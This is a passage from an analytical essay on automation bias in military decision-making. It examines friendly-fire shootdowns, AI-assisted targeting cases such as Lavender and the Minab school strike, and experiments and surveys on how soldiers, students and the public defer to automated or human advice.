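Operators cannot allow for a fault that nobody has told them about, and their trust may have been reasonable given what they knew. The stronger evidence against the crew is that, according to the Washington Times, the report contains "multiple data points" that should have marked the jets as friendly. The investigators judged the captain's decision wrong on the information available to him. People on the ship also believed that all friendly aircraft had already landed, which would lead anyone to take an approaching object for an enemy, even with no computer involved.

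The official explanation concerns people more than software. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists too little joint training, poor cohesion and a lack of "forceful backup", the Navy's term for speaking up when a colleague is about to make a mistake. The Gettysburg had operated with the carrier's group on only 7 of the previous 45 days. After the first launch, someone said "Stop shooting at us" over the radio, but the officer in charge of the group's watch gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes. Task & Purpose reports that investigators found the group's admiral should have prevented the shot at the second jet, though he would have had little time because the two launches came about a minute apart.

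The IFF fault extended beyond the Gettysburg. A Navy officer told reporters that it ran "across the board", and the service has spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis software since the accident. More than 30 of its warships had taken part in the fighting in the region, yet this is the only friendly aircraft they are known to have destroyed. Other crews may have compensated for the fault, or they may not have faced jets returning during an attack.

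### Three F-15s over Kuwait

On 2 March 2026, early in the war between the United States and Iran, three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait. All six crew members ejected safely. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributed the losses to "Kuwaiti air defenses". CENTCOM promised more information after it investigated the cause.

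Many people understood this to mean a Patriot battery. On 5 March, New Lines Magazine's *A 'Friendly Fire' Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) called that the general consensus and linked the incident to a dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic over fully automated weapons, though it also mentioned a competing report. A day earlier, The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026) had relayed a Wall Street Journal story in which people familiar with the first reports blamed a Kuwaiti fighter jet.

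Video evidence soon suggested that the fighter was responsible. TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18’s Triple Friendly Fire Shootdown Gets Stranger By The Day* (2026) describes footage, probably genuine, of an F/A-18 close to a burning F-15E, which suggests a short-range heat-seeking missile. A former F/A-18 pilot told TWZ that in such a shot the aircraft's radar locks on to a target, and the display gives a "shoot" cue if the missile can reach it. The cue does not identify the aircraft, so the pilot has to know whose it is already, from what he can see or from controllers on the ground.

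If this account is right, an automated classifier had little or no part in the shootdown. The former pilot could imagine one accidental launch but not three, and he thought that even bad directions from the ground would barely explain it. Visual identification is not a reliable safeguard either. In 1994 two American F-15 pilots shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over Iraq after looking at them, killing 26 people.

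Binnie (2026) reports in *Iranian F-5 pilots claim credit for Kuwaiti friendly fire shootdowns* that three Iranian pilots told state television in June that their own raid on an American camp in Kuwait had caused the confusion. They had an obvious interest in claiming credit, though enemy aircraft overhead would make a mistaken shot easier to understand. The United States has apparently published no findings on the cause, so what the Kuwaiti pilot saw on his display and what controllers told him remain unknown.

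The public knows even less about the case of an American F-16 pilot who ejected near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December 2026. CBS News' *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz* (2026) quotes CENTCOM's explanation, "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft". Scripps News' *F-16 crashed near Strait of Hormuz due to 'incorrect targeting'* (2026) dates that explanation to two days after the crash. It could equally describe a wrong label on a screen, a pilot who misjudged what he saw, or a pilot who selected the wrong target.

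### Lavender and Minab

Staff who choose targets with the help of AI usually have more time to decide than a missile crew, so over-reliance would be harder to excuse. It is also more difficult for outsiders to establish.

The best-known allegation concerns Lavender, an Israeli system that identifies suspected members of Hamas. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) summarises a report by the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine, which found that military personnel early in the Gaza war often acted as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender's choices, despite evidence that it was wrong as much as 10% of the time.

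The Israeli military disputes the magazine's account. It has described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence sources, and has said that its rules require analysts to examine each target independently. Those rules do not show what analysts did under pressure. But the magazine's account relies on unnamed insiders describing their own work, and the military has not published how often analysts rejected a name.

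If the 10% means that 1 in 10 of the people Lavender marked did not belong to Hamas, staff who approved 1,000 names would approve 100 wrong ones. A check that rejected half of the wrong names and 5% of the right ones would leave 50 wrong names among 905, or about 5.5%. Even this modest check would probably have needed information that Lavender lacked.

Approving every name is not necessarily automation bias, however. An officer who thinks the system is nearly always right, when it is wrong one time in ten, relies on it too much. An officer who knows the error rate and approves the names anyway understands the system's accuracy and has decided to accept the deaths that follow. Better information about that accuracy might change the first officer's behaviour, but the second already has it. According to the magazine, evidence of the errors existed, but which description fits depends largely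 on how many of those who approved strikes knew of it and what their commanders had told them to accept.

The second case is a strike on an elementary school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026, the first day of the war. It killed more than 150 people, most of them children. American forces were using Palantir's Maven Smart System. Summers (2026) writes in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* that the system helped generate and prioritise targets in that war. Keating reports that outdated data in the system probably caused the strike, but that questions remain about Maven's part in it. Palantir has since changed the system so that it rechecks the underlying intelligence before making a recommendation.

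If the data was outdated, this failure differs from a classifier misreading a good picture, because the software could process an old record perfectly and still recommend a school as a target. A reviewer who looked up the site in the same database would find the same record and agree. Only newer information, such as a recent photograph, could have provided an independent check, and the public does not know whether reviewers had any or looked for it.

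More reviewers would not necessarily have helped. Summers explains that in British targeting, the legal adviser assesses whether a strike would be lawful and the policy adviser assesses whether it would be wise. Both rely on the record of what the target is, so if the building has changed since the record was made, even careful advisers can reach the wrong conclusion.

Critics also point to speed. The school was one of 1,000 targets that American forces struck that day, or about one every 86 seconds. That is not the time spent reviewing each target, because many people can work at once and could have begun days earlier. Half an hour of review per target would have taken 500 working hours, or one eight-hour shift for about 63 people. The number of strikes makes hasty approval more likely but does not prove it. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate,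 critics warn*, reports that witnesses at a congressional hearing in September doubted whether human approval was enough to ensure control. Testing that doubt for Minab would require the record of who approved the target and what they consulted.

### The Chinese ship

In September 2026 CNN reported that an AI-assisted error had nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East. According to Keating, the US military believed the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme because an analyst who had used AI misidentified the cargo in an "entirely false" intelligence report. Military aircraft were already in the air when somebody discovered the mistake, and one of CNN's sources thought it had almost started a war.

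Keating calls this an apparent textbook example of automation bias. The analyst evidently passed on a false conclusion, which was a commission error if an AI tool supplied it. But CNN's report does not explain how the analyst used the tool, whether the tool invented the cargo or accurately summarised a bad source, or whether the analyst had contrary evidence. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, told Keating that bad intelligence officers had always failed to question where their information came from, and that AI makes it easier to be confident and harder to see the source.

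Keating also describes automation bias partly through a pattern in which automation reduces total errors but raises the share that humans cause. That pattern can arise without any bias. If machines cause 80 errors and people cause 20, the human share is 20%. If better machines cause only 20, the human share rises to 50%, although people make as many mistakes as before.

How the error was discovered is unknown, although that would be the most useful detail for judging human oversight. Somebody may have compared the report with a shipping record or asked the analyst for a source, which would mean that an independent check worked, though very late. The discovery may also have been luck. Either way, it shows that people later in the process could still stop an operation that rested on a false report.

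As with Alpha battery's restraint in 2003, the public seldom hears about such catches. The Sides' correct judgement became known because the Vincennes fired, and the Gettysburg's decision to spare the third Super Hornet became known because the first one crashed. The ship story reached reporters because the operation had gone so far. A better-known exception is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 declined to report an apparent American missile launch that a computer had wrongly detected. When an analyst deletes a bad recommendation, it doesn't make the news, and the only record may be a log entry that his military keeps secret.

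## Laboratory experiments on faulty recommendations

Accident investigators have one wrong decision to study and little to compare it with. In a laboratory, researchers choose when the automated aid errs, know the right answer every time, and can give the same task to people without an aid, so they can count the errors it prevents as well as those it causes. Volunteers often follow wrong advice, and in those cases they usually do worse than people without advice. Showing that they rely on the aid too much is harder, because an aid that causes some errors may prevent many more.

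### A simulated cockpit

Much of this research builds on the simulated flight experiment in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999). Eighty students flew eight short flights each, during which they had to press a button in response to 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone or the aircraft passing a point on the map. Half of the students also had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to press. It gave the right instruction for 88 events, a wrong instruction for six and no alert for the other six.

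Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 (41%) of the six events it failed to announce, while students without the aid missed an average of 0.18 (3%) of the same events. Students followed the aid's wrong instructions 65% of the time, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

Skitka's report to NASA on the same experiment contains enough figures to show where the aid helped and where it did harm.

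| Events | Number | Correct with the aid | Correct without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid gave the right instruction | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Aid gave no alert | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Aid gave a wrong instruction | 6 | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All events | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The 6.0 comes from subtracting the other two results from the total. It is a perfect score because students without the aid received no wrong instructions to follow.

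In the 1999 experiment, students with a highly but not perfectly reliable aid got five more of the 100 events right than students without one. They gained about 11 correct responses from the aid's good instructions and lost about six through its failures. The article's abstract states that people without automation outperformed those with such an aid, but this is true only of the 12 events on which the aid failed.

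Whether the aid helps overall depends on how often it fails and how much harm each kind of error does. On average, each good instruction added about 0.13 correct responses, and each failure removed about 0.51. If the students had treated a worse aid in the same way, it would have stopped being useful once it failed on about one event in five. If acting on a wrong instruction did more than about 2.3 times as much harm as any other mistake, the students with the aid would have done more harm in total, although they made fewer mistakes.

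The students in the cockpit experiment estimated that the aid announced about 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%, and nearly all of them remembered that it could fail. Hawley's study of Patriot crews left open whether the crews trusted the computer because the Army had taught them to or because a label stops people from looking further. The students followed the aid despite underestimating it, so overestimating an aid's accuracy can't be the whole explanation for relying on it.

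Students who thought the aid gave more wrong instructions made fewer errors of both kinds. Suspicion may have made them check, or the students who checked most may have noticed the most failures.

The students with the aid also showed little sign of saving effort for other work, such as keeping the moving target centred with the joystick. They were not significantly better at this than those without the aid, and both rated the session as equally difficult and said they had tried equally hard. This counts against the view that operators depend on an imperfect aid in order to do better on other work, at least for a task of this kind.

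### Status or recommendation

In *Status or Recommendation*, Crocoll and Coury (1990) tested decision aids in a simulated air-defence task in which volunteers identified aircraft. Some volunteers received status information, which gave the machine's judgement of what the aircraft was and left the choice of action to them. Others received recommendations on what to do about the aircraft, and a third group received both. All three kinds of aid helped when the machine was right. When it was wrong, the recommendations lowered performance more than the status information did.

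A likely reason is that an operator given status information still has to decide what follows from it, and may notice something that does not fit while doing so. A recommendation lets the operator skip this step.

The distinction is less clear at a Patriot console. The label "anti-radiation missile" describes an object, so formally it is status information. But the rules of engagement allowed the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado to fire on that label alone, which left them little to decide. Telling operators only how the system classifies a track will not preserve their judgement if a rule already ties each label to an action.

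Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007), in *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task*, varied both the kind of help and its reliability. Eighteen volunteers matched friendly units with enemy targets. The computer either organised the information or also suggested which pairing to choose, and its help was correct 60% or 80% of the time. Correct help made decisions faster. With the 80% version, wrong help reduced accuracy more when the computer had suggested a choice than when it had only organised the information. With the 60% version, both kinds of wrong help reduced accuracy, and only organising the information had no advantage. The sample was small, but the result agrees with Crocoll and Coury's.

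The US Navy faced the same design choice with the Tactical Tomahawk, a cruise missile that an operator can redirect in flight. The Navy expected that one strike might involve 128 missiles, and someone would have to choose which to send if a new target appeared. In *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, Cummings and Guerlain tested whether the computer should recommend a missile.

Sixty-four students trained for about an hour and a half, and each then received two problems on paper. Each problem included a grid of missiles and targets that showed how much time remained to redirect each missile. In one problem, the grid also showed the computer's ranking of the three missiles that could do the job. For half of the students, this ranking was wrong because the computer's formula could not take into account intelligence that they had.

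Students decided faster with the ranking, and equally fast whether it was right or wrong. Overall, they were about as accurate with it as without it. But those who received a wrong ranking gave more wrong answers than those who received a correct one (*p* = 0.024).

The intelligence gave these students relevant information that the machine did not have, an advantage the crews of 2003 mostly lacked. Some students still chose the computer's answer. They took no longer when the ranking was wrong than when it was right, which suggests that many did not stop to resolve the conflict between the ranking and the intelligence.

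The problem that came with the wrong ranking also required students to use an extra piece of intelligence, which may have made it harder with or without a computer, and Cummings and Guerlain do not report how students did on it without the ranking. They also compared two halves of the class with a statistical test meant for paired answers, so the exact *p*-value deserves little weight.

The designers split the task in response. The computer would find every missile with enough fuel and the right warhead, a tedious search that follows fixed rules, but would not rank them. The operator would make the final choice unaided until the designers knew more about how people made it.

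Cummings and Guerlain also cite an experiment by Sarter and Schroeder (2001) on pilots dealing with ice on their aircraft. Pilots with accurate advice did better than pilots with none, and pilots with wrong advice did worse. Sarter and Schroeder concluded that designers should prefer displays that only present information unless the aid is perfectly reliable. Taken literally, this would rule out almost every aid that makes recommendations, including many that do more good than harm. Students in the cockpit experiment did better with the aid, even though it failed on 12 events in 100.

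Status displays also take longer to use. A person choosing where to send a cruise missile that is circling overhead may have time for this, but a crew facing a Scud probably does not. Cummings and Guerlain used a ten-level scale of automation, on which Patriot ranks higher than the design they chose. At level 1, the human does everything, and the Tomahawk designers put the final choice there. At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves, as in Patriot's semi-automatic mode. At level 6, the human has a limited time to veto the suggestion, as in Patriot's automatic mode.

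### Deciding whether to kill

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) gave people advice that contained no information. They framed the task as drone warfare and reminded participants that mistakes could kill children.

In each of 12 trials, participants saw eight grey images of possible targets for 0.65 seconds each. Four carried a symbol for enemies and four a symbol for civilian allies. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants said which symbol it had carried and how confident they were. Next, a robot gave its opinion, and participants answered again and decided whether to fire a missile or withdraw.

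The robot told participants that it could make mistakes and that the decision was theirs. It agreed with them at random in half of the trials, regardless of the right answer. Participants did not learn during the task whether any answer had been correct.

The researchers ran the experiment in a university laboratory with 135 people and then online with 423. The first row of the table gives the switching rate, the share of trials in which a person changes an initial answer after seeing advice.

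| | Laboratory | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Kept their identification when the robot agreed | 98.8% | 97.8% |
| Changed their decision about firing when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Accuracy before the advice | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The final row covers only the trials in which the robot disagreed with the participant. People almost always kept their answer when the robot agreed, so their accuracy over all trials must have fallen less, to roughly 63% in the laboratory and 53% online. Online participants started well above chance and ended only slightly above it.

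Participants who had been right at first were less likely to change their answer than those who had been wrong. Based on the laboratory averages, participants abandoned an estimated 53% of their right answers and 72% of their wrong ones. The likelihood ratio, used earlier for a crew reviewing alerts, is therefore about 1.35, so accepting the advice was weak evidence that it was correct. The same calculation for the online group gives 70% and 62%, which reverses the pattern and contradicts the study's statistical model. The calculation assumes that participants' first answers were as accurate on trials where the robot disagreed as on the others, which may not have been true online.

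Holbrook and colleagues suggest that people might have been expected to work out that the robot was faulty, since it disagreed with them half the time. Whether they could have depends on how accurate they thought they were. Someone who knows he is right 72% of the time would expect a perfect robot to disagree with him on 28% of trials, so disagreement on half would be a warning. But someone who thinks he is guessing would expect even a perfect robot to disagree half the time.

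Many participants were probably closer to the second position. Their average confidence before the advice was about 55 on a 0-to-100 scale. The online group rated the robot at 3.78 out of 5 for this task and themselves at 2.85. A person who held these beliefs and received no feedback had some reason to switch. The mistake was partly overrating the robot and partly underrating themselves, and a warning about the robot would address only the first.

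Participants' confidence rose by about 16 points when the robot agreed with them, even though its agreement carried no information. Their confidence fell by eight or nine points when the robot disagreed and they kept their original answer. The soldiers near Karbala also grew more confident as posts with the same kind of equipment repeated one another's report. In both cases, people treated agreement as confirmation without knowing whether it was independent.

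The robot's appearance made little difference. In the laboratory, participants who faced a life-sized humanoid machine deferred to it about as much as those who saw it projected on a screen. Online, people changed their identification in 67.9% of disagreements with an animated humanoid that reacted to their choices, 68.9% with a plain machine that spoke the same words, and 65.1% with a plain machine that showed only its answer in a text box. Conversation may therefore have added a few percentage points, but most of the effect occurred when the machine showed only a text label, which is closer to what a missile crew sees.

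The robot's perceived intelligence mattered more. People who rated it as more intelligent were more likely to switch, which suggests that they were deferring to its supposed competence and not just being polite.

### Machines and human advisers

Holbrook and colleagues accept that it is unsurprising for uncertain people to change their minds when someone disagrees, but they consider the high rate at which participants did so notable. The experiment had no human adviser for comparison, so it cannot show whether people would have deferred less to a person who gave the same random answers.

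In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) compared robot and human advisers in a study of 62 US military cadets. For three months the cadets worked in a simulated command centre with an adviser that helped them gather intelligence and validate targets. The adviser was a robot for 41 cadets and a human for 21. Each cadet then faced a wartime dilemma with five options, ranging from sacrificing all the soldiers to save all the civilians to doing the reverse.

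After the cadets had made a first choice, their adviser recommended in writing the option with the fewest total deaths, which meant sacrificing the civilians. Of the 41 cadets with a robot adviser, 20 changed their choice, as did 10 of the 21 with a human adviser. The adviser then recommended protecting the civilians instead, though more soldiers would die, and 28 of the 30 who had changed their choice changed it again. About half of the 30 returned to their first choice.

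The rates of 49% and 48% are almost the same, but the groups were so small that a true difference of up to 25 percentage points in either direction would be compatible with these results. Tossell and colleagues also had no group that answered three times without advice, so some cadets might have changed their minds even without it. Because the dilemma has no right answer, the experiment measures the robot's influence but cannot show that anyone relied on it too much.

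Part of what people call automation bias may be a general readiness to take advice. The captain of the Vincennes acted on a sailor's wrong report about altitude while the ship's computer had the right figure. If people defer to human and machine advisers alike, then replacing a computer with a human adviser will not protect them from bad advice, and teaching them to distrust computers in particular would miss much of the problem. The nine-country survey by Horowitz and Kahn and the West Point experiment by Kahn and colleagues directly compare the two kinds of adviser on the task of identifying aircraft.

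### Errors without haste or distraction

Parasuraman and Manzey's review tied poor monitoring to competing work. Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, reviewed a different set of studies and found automation bias in people doing a single task, usually a diagnosis that was hard to check. They concluded that the bias is associated with the mental effort a decision demands, as well as with doing several tasks at once. Giving operators fewer tasks may therefore leave much of the problem unsolved.

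*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* describes an experiment in which participants prescribed medicines with and without computer alerts. Correct alerts reduced the number of prescribing errors that participants missed by 38% to 47%, compared with having no alerts. When the computer failed to warn of an error, participants missed 25% to 33% more. They acted on false alarms in more than half of cases. Interruptions and more complicated cases did not affect these errors, contrary to what the researchers had expected.

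The Holbrook experiments also fit this pattern. Participants had no second task, and the image stayed on the screen for as long as they wanted to think. The time did not help much because their only evidence besides the robot's opinion was a fading memory. The officers at Alpha battery in 2003 also had more time than those at Echo, but they used it to get new evidence by looking up a track's flight data.

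More recent studies of AI tools also suggest that people may not notice when the advice has made them worse. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* (2026) describes a study by Ong and others in which clinicians worked through difficult eye cases with and without a conversational AI system. With the AI, they felt more confident and found the work easier, even on cases where they switched from a right answer to a wrong one. Confidence rose without justification in about a third of cases. An army that asks its analysts whether an AI tool is helping them may therefore get a misleading answer.

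People can also keep making a faulty adviser's mistakes after it is taken away. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* found this in three experiments in which people classified images with help from a biased AI system. They did not improve as they did more trials by themselves, and they carried the bias over to ambiguous images. If they had only been out of practice, they should have recovered gradually, so it looks more like they learned the wrong rule.

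This is a problem for armies, because a common way to preserve a human check is to let operators sometimes work without the machine. An operator who has learned from the machine what a missile looks like may repeat its errors even when it is switched off, so his agreement with it would not count as an independent second opinion.

Lancaster University's *Why relying on AI may lead to poor decision making* describes an experiment in which people saw real and computer-generated faces with guidance that they believed came from a human or an AI. Participants with a positive view of AI appeared more likely to be misled by AI tools. If the same holds for soldiers, those most eager to volunteer for a new targeting system might be less suited to checking its output.

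### Why a better aid can weaken the check

The reliability paradox is Lyell and Coiera's finding, mentioned earlier, that people make more errors with a consistently accurate aid. It compares consistent aids with inconsistent ones, which is not quite the same as comparing good aids with bad ones. People have more reason to check an aid whose accuracy varies than a steady one, so in principle even a consistently mediocre aid could make them less vigilant. Rovira and colleagues' result is closer to a test of accuracy itself, because status information had an advantage over recommendations only with their more reliable aid. Lyell and Coiera also caution that few studies in this field tested the size of the bias against a control group.

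A better aid can reduce the total number of errors even if it makes people less watchful. In a hypothetical case, an operator reviews 1,000 labels and becomes much less careful when the machine improves.

| | Machine wrong 10% of the time | Machine wrong 2% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | 100 | 20 |
| Share the operator catches | 60% | 20% |
| Wrong labels he catches | 60 | 4 |
| Wrong labels that get through | 40 | 16 |

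The number that gets through is

errors = *N* × *e* × (1 − *c*)

where *N* is the number of labels, *e* the machine's error rate and *c* the share of its errors that the operator catches. With the better machine, the operator misses 80% of the errors instead of 40%. An experiment that scored only this share would find that his automation bias had doubled, although the number of errors had fallen by 60%.

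If the operator had kept catching 60% of the errors, only eight would have got through instead of 16. That extra care would catch eight more errors in 1,000 labels, or one for every 125 he checked, compared with one for every 17 when he checked the worse machine carefully. Whether this is worth the effort depends on the harm each error does. Checking 125 labels to prevent one bad prescription may or may not be a good use of a doctor's day, but few people would object if the error would kill an aircrew and there was time to check.

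Total errors can rise even when the machine improves. If the machine's error rate halves from 10% to 5% but the operator's catch rate drops from 60% to 10%, then 45 errors per 1,000 cases get through instead of 40. The improvement reduces total errors only if the operator's miss rate grows by a smaller factor than the machine's error rate shrinks. The remaining errors may also be the hardest to see, since engineers tend to fix the obvious faults first.

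The larger danger comes when conditions change. Suppose the improved machine is used in a different war and its error rate returns to 10%. If the operator still catches only 20% of its errors, 80 get through per 1,000 classifications, twice as many as with the old machine and the watchful operator. Patriot's history is somewhat similar. Crews took their confidence from 1991 into a war in which friendly aircraft surrounded them. Tests under familiar conditions would not have revealed how little operators were still checking.

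### From the laboratory to a missile crew

Most of the volunteers in the cockpit and Tomahawk experiments were students, as were Holbrook's laboratory participants, and none of them did this work for a living. Skilled operators might notice more errors, but experience does not remove the problem, as the pilots in Sarter and Schroeder's study and the clinicians in Ong's show. Pilots used to modern computerised cockpits also made automation errors when Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested them with airline-type automation.

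Those pilots were also likely to remember cues that had never appeared but would have matched the machine's message. Similarly, after a real accident, a soldier who sincerely recalls seeing a track behave like a missile may be remembering what the label led him to expect. Recorded data are better evidence, but none of the recorders in Echo's battalion was working.

Laboratory machines also fail much more often than real ones. The aid in the cockpit experiment failed on 12% of events, Rovira's failed on 20% or 40%, and the advice from Holbrook's robot was useless. Researchers need frequent failures to measure anything within an hour, but these failures also give participants many chances to learn that the machine makes mistakes. A Patriot crew might go a whole career without seeing a friendly aircraft labelled as a missile. If people are less watchful when a machine seldom fails, these experiments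 will tend to underestimate how much real crews rely on their machines.

Other features of the laboratory have the opposite effect. Volunteers face no consequences for mistakes, so some of them may not have bothered to check. They may also reasonably assume that researchers would not supply useless advice. A soldier has stronger reasons to take care, though he may also have stronger reasons to trust equipment that his own army issued.

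Most volunteers worked alone, while a Patriot crew has three people and a chain of command. Skitka's student pairs did no better than individuals, but both students in a pair watched the same simple screen. Their result is little evidence of whether it would help to add a second person with different information, such as an air force controller who knows which aircraft are returning.

The experiments also resemble Patriot's semi-automatic mode more than its automatic one. The students in the cockpit had to press a button to follow a wrong instruction, and Holbrook's participants had to choose to fire. In automatic mode, agreeing with the machine requires no action, so people would probably be even slower to contradict it, although none of these experiments tested this.

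The biggest difference is fear, since Holbrook's participants imagined killing strangers and were in no danger themselves. They were more willing to give up an "enemy" identification than a "civilian" one, which the researchers interpret as reluctance to kill even in a simulation. A crew that sees a missile heading for its own position is likely to lean the other way, because its members may die if they hold fire. Such a crew would probably accept more false alarms than volunteers would. Some of that difference would be justified, but an experiment in which nobody can be hurt cannot show how much.

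## Survey experiments with the public and with future officers

Few of the laboratory experiments gave soldiers and civilians the same task. A survey experiment makes that comparison easier because thousands of people can complete a short task in an online questionnaire under the same conditions.

Horowitz and Kahn gave such a task to 9,000 adults in nine countries in 2022. In 2025 they and a colleague repeated it with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. The three compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. The cadets followed wrong advice from an AI less than half as often, which the researchers took as a sign that military education can reduce automation bias. But the cadets were also much better at the task, so they had less reason to take advice.

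### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

About 1,000 people took part in each of the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Sweden, Australia, Japan, South Korea, China and Russia. The Chinese and Russian samples included only city dwellers. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each one belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's, using the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. They practised on five aircraft with no time limit and learned after each one whether they had been right.

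Ten more aircraft followed, each partly hidden and with a time limit of 10 or 7 seconds. The first five were easier. In the hardest pictures, one of the three features was completely hidden, so a person could not always work out the answer.

After each answer, a "team member" gave an opinion. The survey described this adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested and trained for the task or still undergoing testing. The survey then reminded people of their first answer and let them keep or change it. In about one in nine trials, the survey told people that their team could not reach them, and their first answer stood.

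The researchers randomized whether the advice was right, so it was right about half the time, no matter how well tested the adviser was supposed to be. Because there were only two possible answers, the advice was no more accurate than a coin toss, but respondents did not know this.

People changed their answer in 23% of the trials with advice. Random advice contradicts a first answer about half the time, so they changed their answer in at most about 46% of disagreements. Holbrook's participants did so more often when their random robot disagreed with them.

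### Knowing a little about AI

Horowitz and Kahn expected people's reliance on AI to depend on how much they knew about it. They gave each person an AI background score between 0 and 1, based on quiz questions, exposure to the subject, and experience such as programming or using AI applications. They estimated that people with the lowest score changed their answer in 20% of trials with AI advice, compared with 25% for people with a middling score and 16% for people with the highest score.

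They attribute this curve to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their understanding of it. On this theory, people who know nothing about AI are wary of it, those who know a little trust it too much, and those who know a lot can tell when to check it.

People with the least AI background changed 20% of their answers, and those with the most changed 16%. Horowitz and Kahn describe the first group as slightly averse to algorithms and the second as well calibrated. The switching rates alone do not establish these descriptions, because a person can change answers too often or too seldom at either rate, depending on whether the changes correct mistakes or introduce them.

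Horowitz and Kahn also counted how many of the changes made on an algorithm's advice were corrections. Among people who had done badly during practice, the share was about half for those with the least AI background and nearly 70% for those with the most. This supports the idea that people who know more about AI use it more selectively, at least if they are weak at the task.

Few people had scores near the top of the scale. Three-quarters of respondents scored below about 0.31, and the highest score in the summary table is 0.86. The fitted curve changes the log-odds of switching by

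1.289*x* − 1.547*x*²

where *x* is the background score. Starting from 20% at *x* = 0, this reaches 25% at about 0.42 and gives 16% only at a perfect score of 1.0, which nobody achieved. At 0.86 it gives about 19%, nearly the same as at the bottom. The rise in the middle is therefore better supported than the fall to 16%.

In the harder rounds, people changed their answers only about 3.5 percentage points more often with AI advice and 4 points more often with human advice. Describing the adviser as extensively tested added slightly less than 2 points, whether the adviser was an AI or a human. This description mainly affected people who already trusted AI and had little effect on those with below-average trust.

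Skill at the task had a clearer effect. People who got all five practice aircraft wrong changed their answers over 25% of the time when an AI advised them, compared with 18% for people who got all five right. The exception was advice from a well-tested human analyst, which led people to change about 24% of their answers whatever their practice score.

People were more likely to follow a well-tested human than a well-tested algorithm, but more likely to follow an unfinished algorithm than an untrained human. A general readiness to take advice may explain much of this, as in the dilemma experiment with cadets.

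### West Point cadets

The researchers compared the cadets with people from the 2022 survey who were no older than 25 and had attended university. Both groups had an average age of about 22. The cadets knew more about AI, scoring 0.53 on the knowledge measure compared with 0.27 for the public group, and were more skeptical of some claims about it. Among the public, those who agreed that AI is on balance more accurate than humans outnumbered those who disagreed by 27 percentage points, while among cadets, those who disagreed outnumbered those who agreed by 7 points.

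| Share of trials in which people changed their answer | Matched public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| AI algorithm | 12.1% | 6.5% |
| Human analyst | 11.1% | 6.1% |
| Adviser described as extensively tested | 11.7% | 8.5% |
| Adviser described as still in testing | 11.4% | 4.6% |

Cadets made almost no distinction between AI and human advisers, but they followed an adviser described as well tested nearly twice as often as one described as unfinished. The matched public sample made little distinction on either basis.

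These rates come from the text of the West Point study, which gives overall figures of 6.5% for the cadets and 11.6% for the matched public. The study's summary tables give about twice those figures, 14% and 23%. The researchers do not explain the gap, but the text may count only some of the changes. Cadets changed their answers less often than the public on either count, but their actual rate is unclear.

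The cadets relied more on a machine described as tested than on one described as untested, as a sensible supervisor would. But the description was misleading in this experiment, because the advice was equally random in both cases. A soldier who adjusts his trust in a machine to what he hears about it depends on the quality of that information, as the Patriot crews did in 2003.

The researchers acknowledge part of this problem. They write that if procedures require soldiers to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the cause of any resulting error lies with senior decision-makers, not a biased operator.

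### What the percentages count

The main comparison covers the easier rounds with AI advice, in which people could in principle work out the right answer from the picture. The matched public followed wrong advice in 9.0% of these rounds and the cadets in 3.9%. A second estimate, which adjusts for differences between the groups such as age, sex and practice score, is about twice as high, at 18.2% for the public (95% confidence interval 15.0% to 21.3%) and 8.3% for the cadets (4.4% to 12.1%).

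The two estimates differ mainly in which trials they include. The first divides the number of errors by the total number of trials, although about half of the trials had correct advice and so gave nobody a chance to follow wrong advice. The second uses only trials with wrong advice. It includes 870 of these, somewhat fewer than half of the 2,108 trials, probably because some people skipped questions that the adjustment needed.

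Both estimates include people whose first answer was already wrong. Wrong advice could not have misled them, because there were only two possible answers and the advice matched theirs. The last row of this table corrects for that, assuming that people did as well in these rounds as in practice, where the public got 52% right and the cadets 77%.

| Easier rounds with AI advice | Matched public | Cadets |
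|---|---|---|
| Trials | 1,592 | 516 |
| Times people followed wrong advice | 143 | 20 |
| Share of all trials | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Share of trials with wrong advice (estimate) | 18% | 8% |
| Share of right answers abandoned when the AI contradicted them (estimate) | 35% | 10% |

By the last measure, the gap between the groups is wider than the researchers reported. Cadets started with more correct answers but gave up fewer of them.

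The corresponding figures for algorithm aversion are harder to accept. The researchers report that the public rejected correct advice in 45.1% of trials and the cadets in 44.4%, and conclude that aversion was far more common than automation bias in both groups. These percentages are also shares of all trials, but the advice was correct in only about half of them. The cadets' 229 rejections would therefore mean that they rejected the AI's advice in about 89% of the roughly 258 trials in which it was right.

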